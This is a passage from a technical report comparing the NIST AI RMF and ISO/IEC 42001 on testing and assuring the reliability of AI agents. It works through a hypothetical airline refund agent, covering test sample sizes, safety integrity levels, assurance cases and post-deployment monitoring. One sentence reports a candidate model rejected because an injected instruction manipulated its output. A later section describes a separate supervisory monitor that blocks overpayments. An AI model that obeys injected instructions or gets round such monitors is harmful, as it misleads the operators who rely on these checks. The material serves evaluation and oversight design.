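### From a pairing to a claim of compliance

A crosswalk invites the following argument:

1. The crosswalk pairs Measure 2.5 with B.6.2.4.
2. The airline satisfies B.6.2.4.
3. Therefore the airline has achieved Measure 2.5.

The crosswalk does pair these two items, but the pairing shows only that they are related, not how.

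The claim that the airline "satisfies" B.6.2.4 is ambiguous because B.6.2.4 is guidance. It could mean that the airline followed every recommendation, including the one on error rates, or only that its auditor found no fault under A.6.2.4, for which a documented test plan may be enough. People tend to establish the second, weaker claim and then argue as if they had established the first.

Even the stronger claim leads to the conclusion only if satisfying one item of a pair always satisfies the other. That isn't true. The crosswalk lists B.6.2.4 beside 12 of the AI RMF's subcategories, including Measure 2.2, which covers the protection of people who take part in evaluations. The airline's plan for testing refunds can satisfy B.6.2.4 without showing that the airline treats trial volunteers properly.

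The argument still fails in a fairer version, where an organisation has to satisfy all the items in a row and not just one, because an organisation can do that with an unreliable agent. Suppose the airline tests its agent on 50 tidy refund requests, sets a pass mark of 48 and scores 50. It meets its own requirements for deployment, files the technical documentation and tells users about the limits it knows of. That covers all four items beside Measure 2.5. But real passengers write in fragments and change their minds halfway through, and the agent gets one in ten of their refunds wrong.

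The argument would work if the two items were equal, or if B.6.2.4 contained everything in Measure 2.5. Neither is the case. In the vocabulary of Scarfone and colleagues, the four pairings are probably better described like this:

- Verification and validation is *integral to* Measure 2.5, because nobody can demonstrate reliability without some form of testing.
- Technical documentation is an *example of* how to record the limits of the results. The airline could record them elsewhere.
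- Information for users is a weaker example, since Measure 2.5 doesn't require anyone to tell users about the limits.
- With deployment, the relationship runs the other way. Measure 2.5 *precedes* it, because the airline needs the test results before it can confirm that the agent meets the requirements for release.

The airline can't conclude from any of these relationships that it has achieved Measure 2.5. But if a requirement is "integral to" the measure, failing the requirement means the airline hasn't achieved the measure. For example, if the airline has never tested its agent, it can't have demonstrated that the agent is reliable, whatever other paperwork it has.

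Conversely, a small company might test its agent very well and keep the results, but never write down a test plan or criteria for using that plan. It would have a good claim to meeting Measure 2.5 but would fail an audit against A.6.2.4.

### Why the matches are many-to-many

Better proofreading would fix the slips in Microsoft's table, but Dhiman argues that the documents' differences in legal status, subject and concept of risk "cannot be mapped away".

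The documents' legal status affects what "met" means in a crosswalk. Only ISO/IEC 42001 provides for auditors, so an outsider may have found that an organisation meets an ISO item, whereas the organisation itself usually judges whether it meets a NIST item.

Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42001 throughout as governing the organisation's management system, but is not quite consistent about the AI RMF. One table gives the framework's subject as the risk-management function, and another gives it as the AI system and the setting in which people use it. Both descriptions fit parts of the framework. The crosswalk pairs Govern 2.2, on staff training, with Clause 7.2, on competence, which is a close match because both concern the organisation's people. Measure 2.5 concerns the AI system, so the crosswalk has to pair it with provisions about the organisation's management system. The crosswalk is therefore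 most dependable on governance and least dependable on reliability.

The documents also treat risk differently. Under the AI RMF, an organisation maps and measures risk in the context where a system operates, while under ISO/IEC 42001, as Dhiman reads it, the organisation assesses risk and continually works to reduce it. This contrast is a little overdrawn, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how a system could affect individuals. But the two approaches can lead to different verdicts. An airline's risk register may list wrong refunds as a minor risk, but they may be a serious problem for one agent during a strike, when thousands of passengers claim at once. Dhiman recommends recording the verdicts separately rather than averaging them.

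As a result, the mapping between controls and outcomes is many-to-many. An organisation has to express the same activity both as an organisational control and as a record about a particular system. For example, an organisation with a policy that every agent must pass a test still needs a record of the test result for version 4 of its refund agent.

Dhiman proposes a taxonomy that compares the documents across five layers (purpose, subject, approach to risk, controls and evidence) and groups the controls into eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight. The organisation keeps a single register that links each control to the clause, subcategory or article it came from and to the evidence for it. This is a sensible way to keep records, but for reliability the domains are coarser than Microsoft's crosswalk. Reliability shares a domain with safety and security, and the matching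 entry for ISO/IEC 42001 is just "Annex A lifecycle and security controls". An airline could fill that domain with good security evidence and have no evidence about wrong refunds.

*Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) separates the subjects more effectively. Its method for choosing a language model scores each candidate out of 10. The method draws on NIST for its robustness and cybersecurity criteria, and counts a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate towards "operational maturity", which makes up 15% of the score. A candidate that fails certain tests is rejected whatever its total, so a certificate cannot make up for the failure. In a small trial, one model scored 7.13 but was rejected because an injected instruction manipulated its output. The researchers chose the weights and the disqualifying tests themselves, and plan to have experts check the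 weights.

### What a crosswalk is good for

Organisations still have good practical reasons to use crosswalks. Dhiman describes companies in which the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, the engineers adopt the AI RMF and the lawyers read the AI Act, each with its own list of AI systems and its own risk register. This wastes work, and the lists can differ. If the engineers' list includes the refund agent and the security team's doesn't, the agent may never come up in an audit. A shared register makes such gaps visible.

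An organisation using *UGAF-ITS* would maintain 20 pieces of evidence where it might otherwise have answered 154 items one at a time. These figures count documents and don't measure the hours or money saved. Dhiman lists measuring the reduction in duplicated work as future research.

*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a design for continuous compliance monitoring in which one automated check updates an organisation's coverage under several frameworks at once, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. If the check fails, the software creates a task with an owner and a recommended fix for every requirement linked to that check.

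That design handles failed checks better than passed ones. A failed check is a good reason to look at every linked requirement, and a false alarm takes an hour of somebody's time. Raising each framework's coverage figure when a check passes automates the faulty argument about Measure 2.5. This may do no harm for controls such as encrypting a database, where the check and the requirement are nearly the same, but a dashboard could show full coverage of reliability requirements because a file called "test report" exists.

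An organisation can use the crosswalk to find evidence, then read the text of each item to decide whether that evidence is sufficient. This takes longer than filling in a spreadsheet but less time than running two separate programmes.

### The twelve reliability metrics and the two documents

The table below lists the twelve metrics of Rabanser and colleagues with the nearest item in each document. It starts from the metrics because a crosswalk, which starts from the documents, leaves out any property that neither document mentions. The matches are this report's own interpretation, and neither NIST nor ISO/IEC has endorsed them.

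A property is "named" if the outcome, clause or control itself calls for it, "permitted" if a general term covers it or guidance offers it as an option, and "absent" if nothing in the document would lead a reader to measure it.

| Metric | Nearest AI RMF subcategory | Nearest ISO/IEC 42001 control |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: outcome | Measure 4.2: named, loosely | A.6.2.4: permitted |
| Consistency: actions chosen | Measure 2.4: absent | A.6.2.8: absent |
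| Consistency: order of actions | Measure 2.4: absent | A.6.2.8: absent |
| Consistency: resources | Measure 2.3: absent | A.4.5: absent |
| Robustness: faults | Measure 2.6: named | A.6.2.4: permitted |
| Robustness: environment | Measure 2.5: permitted | A.6.2.5: permitted |
| Robustness: prompts | Measure 2.3: permitted | A.6.2.4: permitted |
| Predictability: calibration | Map 2.2: permitted | A.6.2.7: absent |
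| Predictability: discrimination | Measure 2.6: permitted | A.6.2.7: absent |
| Predictability: Brier score | Map 2.2: permitted | A.6.2.7: absent |
| Safety: compliance with rules | Measure 2.5: permitted | A.6.2.5: permitted |
| Safety: severity of harm | Map 5.1: named | A.5.4, with Clause 6.1.2: named |

The AI RMF names three of the twelve properties, permits six and lacks three. For ISO/IEC 42001 the figures are one, five and six.

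Some of these judgements are debatable. Outcome consistency counts as named because Measure 4.2 includes the phrase "performing consistently as intended". But the phrase refers to a deployed system and to input from experts. Neither it nor the word "reliable" in Measure 2.5 implies that a tester should run one task five times, so a stricter reader could mark outcome consistency as permitted instead of named.

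Neither document includes the two metrics on actions, although both provide for records of what an agent does. Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring a system's behaviour in production, and A.6.2.8 covers event logs. But identical requests seldom recur in production, so the logs alone will rarely show whether the agent would have acted differently on a second attempt, and someone has to repeat the task deliberately to find out. Auditors also have a reason to want this measurement, because Rabanser and colleagues point out that varying sequences of actions make compliance harder to audit.

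The documents differ most on predictability. Under Map 2.2 of the NIST framework, an organisation documents the limits of a system's knowledge, and under Measure 2.6 the system has to fail safely beyond those limits. An engineer could reasonably take this as a reason to check whether an agent's confidence drops beyond those limits. ISO/IEC 42001 has people in the organisation document the system's limitations, but it doesn't address whether the system itself can detect them.

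Both documents cover severity of harm, but as a staff forecast of how bad a failure could be. Rabanser and colleagues' metric is based on the violations an agent committed in testing, which may be worse than the forecast.

Changing every "absent" to "permitted" would be a defensible but uninformative reading, because both documents allow an organisation to measure whatever it likes. Even when a document names a requirement, that guarantees little. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly concludes that complying with the AI RMF does not establish how reliable an agent is, and that ISO/IEC 42001 contains no claim about how any particular agent behaves.

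*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, compares how the two documents treat hallucination. NIST's Generative AI Profile addresses it directly. The nearest match in ISO/IEC 42001 is A.6.2.4. The study describes A.6.2.4 as having no prescriptions or further guidance, but this overlooks the advice in Annex B.

Other ISO/IEC documents give more specific help. ISO/IEC TS 25058 covers evaluating the quality of AI systems, and iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024* recommends it for writing acceptance criteria and designing test cases. Like the companion standards, it is optional.

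### A refund agent with 10,000 requests a day

Suppose an airline's agent will handle 10,000 refund requests a day, and management allows at most 100 wrong refunds a day. Before release, staff draw a random sample of 1,000 past requests and run the agent once on each, using a copy of the payment system. The agent gets 22 wrong. At that rate, about 220 refunds a day would be wrong.

The airline can write one report on this test and use it for both documents:

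| Part of the report | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement for correct refunds, and the limit with its approval | Map 1.5, Map 1.6 | Clause 6.1, A.6.2.2 |
| The sample, the correct answers, the scoring rules and the software versions | Measure 2.1 | A.6.2.4, A.7.4 |
| The results, with margins of error | Measure 2.3, Measure 2.5 | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5 |
| What the agent did when the payment system timed out | Measure 2.6 | A.6.2.4 |
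| The conditions nobody tested | Measure 1.1, Measure 2.5 | A.6.2.7 |
| The decision on release, with a date and reasons | Manage 1.1 | A.6.2.5 |

Others would classify some of these parts differently. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a method for evaluating generative AI in companies, has a similar table that also covers the AI Act and banking rules. It puts the test set under the data controls of Annex A, much as above, but the release decision under Clause 9.3, on management review. A.6.2.5 seems a closer fit for that decision because it makes deployment conditional on meeting requirements, though the choice hardly matters as long as the auditor can find the report.

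A failed test can show that an organization conforms with a control but falls short of the outcome that the crosswalk pairs with it. The airline's agent missed the limit by a wide margin, so the airline hasn't achieved Measure 2.5. But the test report is excellent evidence of conformity with A.6.2.4, because the airline defined a test, ran it, and caught a bad agent before any passenger used it. The airline would have trouble with A.6.2.5 only if it released the agent anyway.

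Neither document would have required the airline to go beyond this single run. Suppose its engineers run each of the 1,000 requests five times anyway. The agent gets 960 right every time, 10 wrong every time, and 30 right in three runs out of five. Its overall success rate is still 97.8%, since 4,890 of the 5,000 runs succeed. But the engineers can now distinguish two kinds of error that looked alike among the 22 in the single run. Of the 220 daily errors, about 100 would come from requests that the agent always gets wrong and about 120 from requests that it sometimes gets right.

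The engineers examine the 10 constant failures and find that in each case the passenger had paid partly with a voucher. The airline can send every voucher request to a clerk, which adds about 100 cases a day and removes 100 errors.

Blocking one type of request won't help with the erratic failures, because they have nothing obvious in common. The airline could instead have the agent calculate every refund twice before paying, and send the request to a clerk if the two results differ. About 300 requests a day are prone to erratic failures, and the agent has a 40% chance of getting each one wrong. If its two attempts are independent, both will be wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so at most 48 wrong refunds a day would get through. Clerks would receive at least 144 requests a day. Calculating twice wouldn't catch errors on the voucher requests, where the agent makes the same mistake on each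 attempt.

With both changes, expected wrong refunds fall from 220 a day to 48 or fewer, which is within the limit. The airline would still have to test the whole new arrangement, including the clerks. But with only the single-run report, the airline would have known that the agent was too unreliable and had little idea what to do about it.

Other useful facts would also have gone uncollected:

- **Whether the agent's confidence means anything.** Suppose clerks have time to check 500 refunds a day, and the airline sends them the 500 about which the agent is least sure. If confidence has no connection with correctness, the clerks will see about 11 of the original 220 errors. If it separates right from wrong perfectly, they will see all 220. The clerks' workload is the same in both cases, and only a test of discrimination can show which one the airline is in.
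- **How much the time per request varies.** The agent may take 20 seconds on average but more than ten minutes in 1% of cases. That leaves 100 passengers a day waiting, and some of them will submit a second request for the same refund.
- **Whether the agent takes its steps in the right order.** In 40 of the 5,000 runs, it might pay first and check the passenger's identity afterwards. The payment records would look perfect, yet the same thing would happen about 80 times a day.

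A written rule would also catch the late identity checks, and both documents allow one. In their airline tests, Rabanser and colleagues used four such rules: no unauthorised changes, correct amounts, an identity check, and no yielding to attempts to get round the policy. They checked the full record of each conversation against these rules because a violation may not show in the outcome.

That record also matters when a passenger disputes a refund. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of how organisations evaluate and govern agents, notes that standards of this kind don't settle what evidence a company must capture to replay a disputed action. For the refund agent, that evidence would include at least the passenger's messages, the model version, the instructions in force and each reply from the payment system. If the airline waits until the first complaint to decide what to record, the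 evidence for that complaint may already be gone.

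## How reliable is reliable enough

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI RMF sets an acceptance threshold, meaning a measured level of performance that a system must reach before anyone may use it. Under Map 1.5 of the AI RMF, the organisation sets its own risk tolerance. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems and airliners work to published figures derived from the harm a failure would do. They have known for decades how hard it is to prove that software meets such a figure.

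### Thresholds that start from the harm

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that electrical or programmable equipment performs, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that a plant calls on only occasionally, each level is a band for the average probability that the function fails when called on. These are the bands that IEC (1997) set in a late draft, and PR electronics, an equipment maker, still prints the same ones on its reference poster:

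| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Secondary sources sometimes misstate SIL 4, the top level. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give it as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, which is lower than the IEC allows anyone to claim for a single system.

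An engineer finds the required safety integrity level (SIL) by working backwards from how often an accident can be tolerated. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* names this tolerable frequency and how often the plant calls on the safety function as the two quantities involved. Suppose the pressure in a reactor gets too high once every ten years, and the reactor explodes if the shutdown fails. Several people could die, so the operator tolerates one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. If the same failure would only spoil a batch of paint, the operator might tolerate it once in 200 years. The shutdown could then fail once in 20 demands, which puts it in SIL 1.

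Aviation regulators set stricter limits for more severe failures: about one per 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure, one per ten million for a "hazardous" one and one per billion for a catastrophic one. They based the catastrophic limit on accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

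Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what the target means for a fleet of aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet. They consider this reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems.

Neither field requires software engineers to prove that their software meets these numbers. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the aviation figure excludes software faults. In a note to its tables, IEC accepts that engineers can predict failure rates only for hardware and must rely on qualitative techniques and judgement for design faults, which include every software bug. Programmers in both fields instead follow prescribed development practices, which get stricter as the possible harm gets worse. The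 contrast with AI standards is therefore smaller than it appears from the numbers.

An airline could still use the same arithmetic for refunds. Suppose its agent handles 10,000 requests a day, and management tolerates 100 small errors a day but only one misdirected payment above €5,000 every ten days. The highest acceptable error rates are then 1 in 100 requests for small errors and 1 in 100,000 for large ones.

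### How many trials a threshold takes

To show that the agent meets a threshold, the airline has to run enough trials that a worse agent would probably have failed at least one. Let p be the highest failure rate the airline will accept. An agent with exactly that rate passes one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the chance of such a lucky run must be no more than 5%:

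(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The number of trials is therefore roughly 3/p.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials without a failure, 95% confidence | Trials without a failure, 99% confidence |
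|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

An annex to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000) lists, in round numbers, how many demands software must have handled without failure to qualify for each level at 95% confidence: 300 for SIL 1, 3,000 for SIL 2, 30,000 for SIL 3 and 300,000 for SIL 4. These figures correspond to the stricter end of each band. A function belongs to SIL 4 if it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which 30,000 successes would be enough to show, but the annex lists 300,000.

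Rabanser and colleagues think that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before people can stop worrying about reliability. By the table above, an airline would need 2,995 trials without an error to show 99.9% accuracy and 299,572 to show 99.999%.

One failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent that averages one mistake every 3,000 requests has a third of the allowed error rate, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would have to average one mistake every 28,000 requests or so. An airline that doesn't want to reject good agents should plan a larger test and allow a few failures in it.

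### What a clean result can hide

The formula depends on conditions that IEC lists beside it, and AI agents break them easily.

The trials have to be independent. Suppose the airline's testers take 100 real requests and have a language model reword each one 30 times, which gives 3,000 trials. If the agent's mistakes depend on the fare rule involved and not on the wording, the testers have effectively run only 100 trials. A perfect score then supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, not 0.1%.

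The test requests also need the same distribution as requests in real use. If 1 passenger in 100 has paid partly with a voucher, and the agent gets all of those refunds wrong, a test set without vouchers will never reveal the problem, however many trials it includes. The agent could pass 300,000 trials and still fail 1% of the time in real use.

Testers must be able to detect failures. Nobody can check 300,000 refunds by hand, so the airline would use a script or another model. If that checker detects only half of the wrong refunds, the failure rate could be twice as high as the formula gives, even when the test finds no failures.

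Finally, the evidence applies to only one version of the system. IEC lets an organisation count a program's operating history only if it will use the identical version with similar inputs. Suppliers of language models replace them every few months, and the airline may change its instructions every week. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no upper limit on how much worse the new one might be. They see no way to become confident in the repaired program except to run it for a long time again.

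At 10,000 requests a day, the agent needs 30 days of live use to handle 300,000 requests. If the supplier updates the model every three weeks, the airline will never collect enough evidence from live use and will have to repeat the test offline after each update.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some failure-rate thresholds are too low for any test to support. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years, and that one failure would still be very weak evidence about the rate.

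Engineers have tried several ways round this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

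Another way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli consider a true joint failure rate of one in ten million hours. Testers could then run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that it was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

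This worry is realistic. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

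Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether experts' prior confidence in a program could make up for the missing tests. They calculate that someone who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours, so an observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of surviving a billion more. A good record with earlier projects also provides limited assurance. If a development method has produced an adequate system in all ten previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh system an 11 in 12 chance of being adequate.

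Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. The IEC has not done so. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while acknowledging that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The argument doesn't excuse an airline from testing its refund agent, because the thresholds are so far apart. At 10,000 requests a day, one wrong refund per 100,000 requests is about one failure every 240 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. They also make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If the agent takes 20 seconds per request and the airline runs 100 copies at once, 300,000 trials take about 17 hours. The difficult part is finding 300,000 representative requests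 for which somebody knows the right answer. The 1993 argument still applies in full to an AI system that controls an aircraft.

### Who should set the threshold

Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers quantify the other risks. Rabanser and colleagues think companies should consider requiring agents to meet reliability thresholds before they go into production, much as aircraft must be certified before they enter service, but they let each company choose its thresholds. The argument for fixing thresholds for each kind of use is that an organisation is a poor judge of its own risk tolerance. The airline with a 60% pass mark chose a figure that its agent could reach, and it could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 if its documents were in order.

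NIST, by contrast, wrote the AI RMF for every sector and leaves the threshold values to human judgement. No single figure would suit every use, and setting one too high can do harm. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Holding the robot to aviation's standard would leave patients with the more dangerous option. Numerical targets also encourage people to game them, which is why NIST's TEVV draft warns about Goodhart's law.

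The point about context rules out a single minimum for all systems, but not numerical requirements in general. IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), is a general standard with a numerical scale, and engineers place each function on it according to the harm and the demand rate. The standard is also meant to help committees write standards for particular sectors, which can take account of everything relevant to the application. A standard for AI agents could work the same way. It might require a rate below 1 in 1,000 for any unchecked error costing a customer more than €500, and set no limit for brainstorming tools.

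Companies can game an outside threshold, but a threshold that a company sets for itself is even easier to game, since the company can choose both the test and the pass mark. An outside threshold removes the choice of pass mark, and using test requests that the developers haven't seen would remove much of the choice of test. A company could still misclassify its system, for example by describing unchecked payments as "drafts". IEC 61508 partly addresses this by requiring someone to assess the safety that a system has achieved and giving that person access to the staff and information involved.

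A better objection to fixed thresholds is that people may stop when they reach one. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, starts from the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, which can mean going beyond any fixed figure. He argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that risks are this low, and that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but won't be practical in every case. He therefore doubts that standards will make measurement an explicit objective. He warns that a team that can measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk if it merely follows a standard. This is a reason to treat a threshold as a minimum rather than to drop it.

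Thresholds based on the consequences of failure seem better than thresholds that each organisation sets for itself, at least for agents that take actions nobody reviews. The main obstacle to setting them is a lack of data. Aviation regulators could start from the number of aircraft that had crashed, but nobody has a comparable record for refund agents. Until someone does, the human baseline that NIST recommends is probably the best starting point.

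### Functional safety for AI

The committees for functional safety, the branch of engineering that covers IEC 61508, have begun to deal with AI. They were wary of it at first. The 2000 edition of IEC 61508 describes using AI to correct faults, and IEC adds a reference to "negative recommendations" about the technique.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is more accommodating and contains only guidance, not requirements. It sorts AI technology into classes by whether it could comply with existing safety standards, and sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on the whole system. Each combination of class and level carries a different relative risk. A simple, well-understood model that only advises an operator is a much easier case than an opaque model that controls the brakes. The report also covers how to derive acceptance criteria, but leaves the figures to the developer.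 It warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the system gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The supervision function is probably the report's most useful idea for an agent built on a language model. It keeps a system within safe limits whatever the AI does. IEC 61508 has an older version called a "safety bag", a monitor on a separate computer, built to a different specification. IEC says it ensures that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions".

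This arrangement makes a low failure rate much easier to support. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay out more than the ticket cost in 1 request in 1,000, and a simple program that compares the two amounts misses 1 such attempt in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an overpayment gets through once in a million requests, or about every 100 days. The airline can support each rate with about 3,000 trials, whereas testing the combination directly would take 3 million. The failures won't be independent if, for example, the agent and the program both read the ticket price from the same faulty record. Independence is more plausible here than for three versions of one program, because comparing two amounts is a different and far easier task than interpreting a passenger's message.

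ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is still in preparation and will contain requirements as well as guidance. Part 1 has the requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a project for use with existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, consists of examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

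Functional safety covers injury, damage to health and similar physical harm, so an airline could apply these documents to refunds only by analogy. They may also be of little use when no simple program can recognise a bad action. For example, a program can easily check whether a refund exceeds the fare, but not whether the agent gave a grieving passenger the wrong advice.

### An assurance case for the refund agent

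An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, a series of standards on systems and software assurance, requires a case to include a main claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions, among other things, but doesn't specify how good the evidence must be. The organisation still chooses its own threshold, but has to defend it to a reader who may disagree.

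The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains why the claim has to be explicit: no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "The refund agent is reliable" is therefore too vague. The airline might claim instead that this version of the agent, together with its software checks and the clerks, produces no more than 100 wrong refunds a day from 10,000 requests in ordinary traffic. It could support the claim like this:

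| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong refunds a day are tolerable | Clerks working alone made 150, and the airline corrects reported errors within a week | Errors that mostly affect people who don't complain |
| The whole arrangement stays below 100 | 8 errors in 2,000 randomly chosen past requests, so at most 0.72%, or 72 a day, with 95% confidence | Real requests that differ from the test requests |
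| No refund exceeds the ticket price | A separate program blocked all 3,000 overpayments that testers forced | A wrong price that both the agent and the program read |
| The evidence applies to the system in use | A record of the model, instructions and tools, and a rule that any change blocks release until staff repeat the test | A supplier that changes the model without notice |

The airline with the 60% pass mark would find the first row hard to fill in. It would have to explain in writing, to any regulator or customer who reads it, why 380 wrong refunds out of every 1,000 are tolerable. The last column gives critics a place to start, and the airline should fill it in as honestly as the others. But the people who write an assurance case usually want the system released and can leave out the doubts that matter most, so the case is only useful if someone who had no part in writing it has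 the power to reject it.

Even a good case leaves some uncertainty, and a small doubt can matter a great deal. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability and should treat their confidence in it formally. Suppose the airline's head of refunds is 95% sure that the test requests resembled real ones. If they did, at most 0.72% of refunds will be wrong. If they didn't, the test is weak evidence, and the rate could be as high as 10%. Weighting the two rates by their probabilities gives 0.95 × 0.72% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1.2%. That is around 120 wrong refunds a day, which is over the limit.

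A larger test of the same kind would hardly help, because most of the doubt is about whether the test used the right requests. A supervised trial, in which clerks check the agent's drafts for real passengers, would help more. If the trial made the head of refunds 99% confident, the same calculation would give about 81 wrong refunds a day.

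## Keeping a system reliable after deployment

The airline's assurance case for its refund agent rests on one version of a model, one set of instructions and last year's passengers, and all of these will change. Operational assurance is justified confidence, kept up to date by evidence from use, that a deployed system performs as required. It has four parts:

- Monitoring is measuring how the agent performs on real requests.
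- Control of changes is checking any change to the model, instructions or tools, if possible before it takes effect.
- Incident response is stopping the damage when something goes wrong, repairing it and telling the people affected.
- Feedback is turning failures in live use into new tests.

An airline needs all four. For example, even if it monitors the agent well, it can't stop the agent from losing money if it has no way to switch it off.

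### What the two documents require after release

| Part | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Define and document how to monitor and maintain the system (A.6.2.6); keep event logs at least while it is in use (A.6.2.8); decide what to measure, how and when (9.1) | Monitor the system and its components in production (Measure 2.4); track known, unforeseen and emerging risks (Measure 3.1) |
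| Control of changes | Control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones (8.1); reassess risks after significant changes (8.2) | Include change management in the monitoring plan (Manage 4.1) |
| Incident response | Plan how to tell users about incidents (A.8.4); correct nonconformities and deal with their consequences (10.2) | Be able to disengage or deactivate the system (Manage 2.4); recover from incidents and tell the people affected (Manage 4.3) |
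| Feedback | Remove the causes of nonconformities and keep improving the management system (Clause 10) | Use field data to identify improvements and declines in performance (Measure 4.3); build improvements into updates (Manage 4.2) |

Every organisation that claims to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 must meet its numbered clauses, but it can leave out the three controls, and the AI RMF is voluntary.

A.6.2.6 is the main control on operation. Like the control on testing, it requires the organisation to define and document its arrangements. In Aviso Consultancy's wording, these should at the minimum include "system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support". The airline must also carry out what it documents, because Clause 8.1 requires it to implement the controls it has chosen.

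Manage 4.3 covers more people than A.8.4 because it includes affected communities as well as users. For example, the agent might cancel a family's whole booking when one parent asks for a refund on a single ticket. A.8.4 doesn't require the airline to plan how to tell the grandmother on the same booking, because only the parent is a user of the agent.

One weakness of Clause 10.2 for reliability is that it applies only when an organisation fails to meet a requirement. If the airline's own limit allows 100 wrong refunds a day, it usually won't have to look for a cause until the agent exceeds that number. An airline that never set a limit might not have to investigate at all. Measure 4.3 depends less on limits because it calls for identifying declines in performance whether or not they cross one. But the airline can't recognise a decline unless it has recorded the agent's earlier performance.

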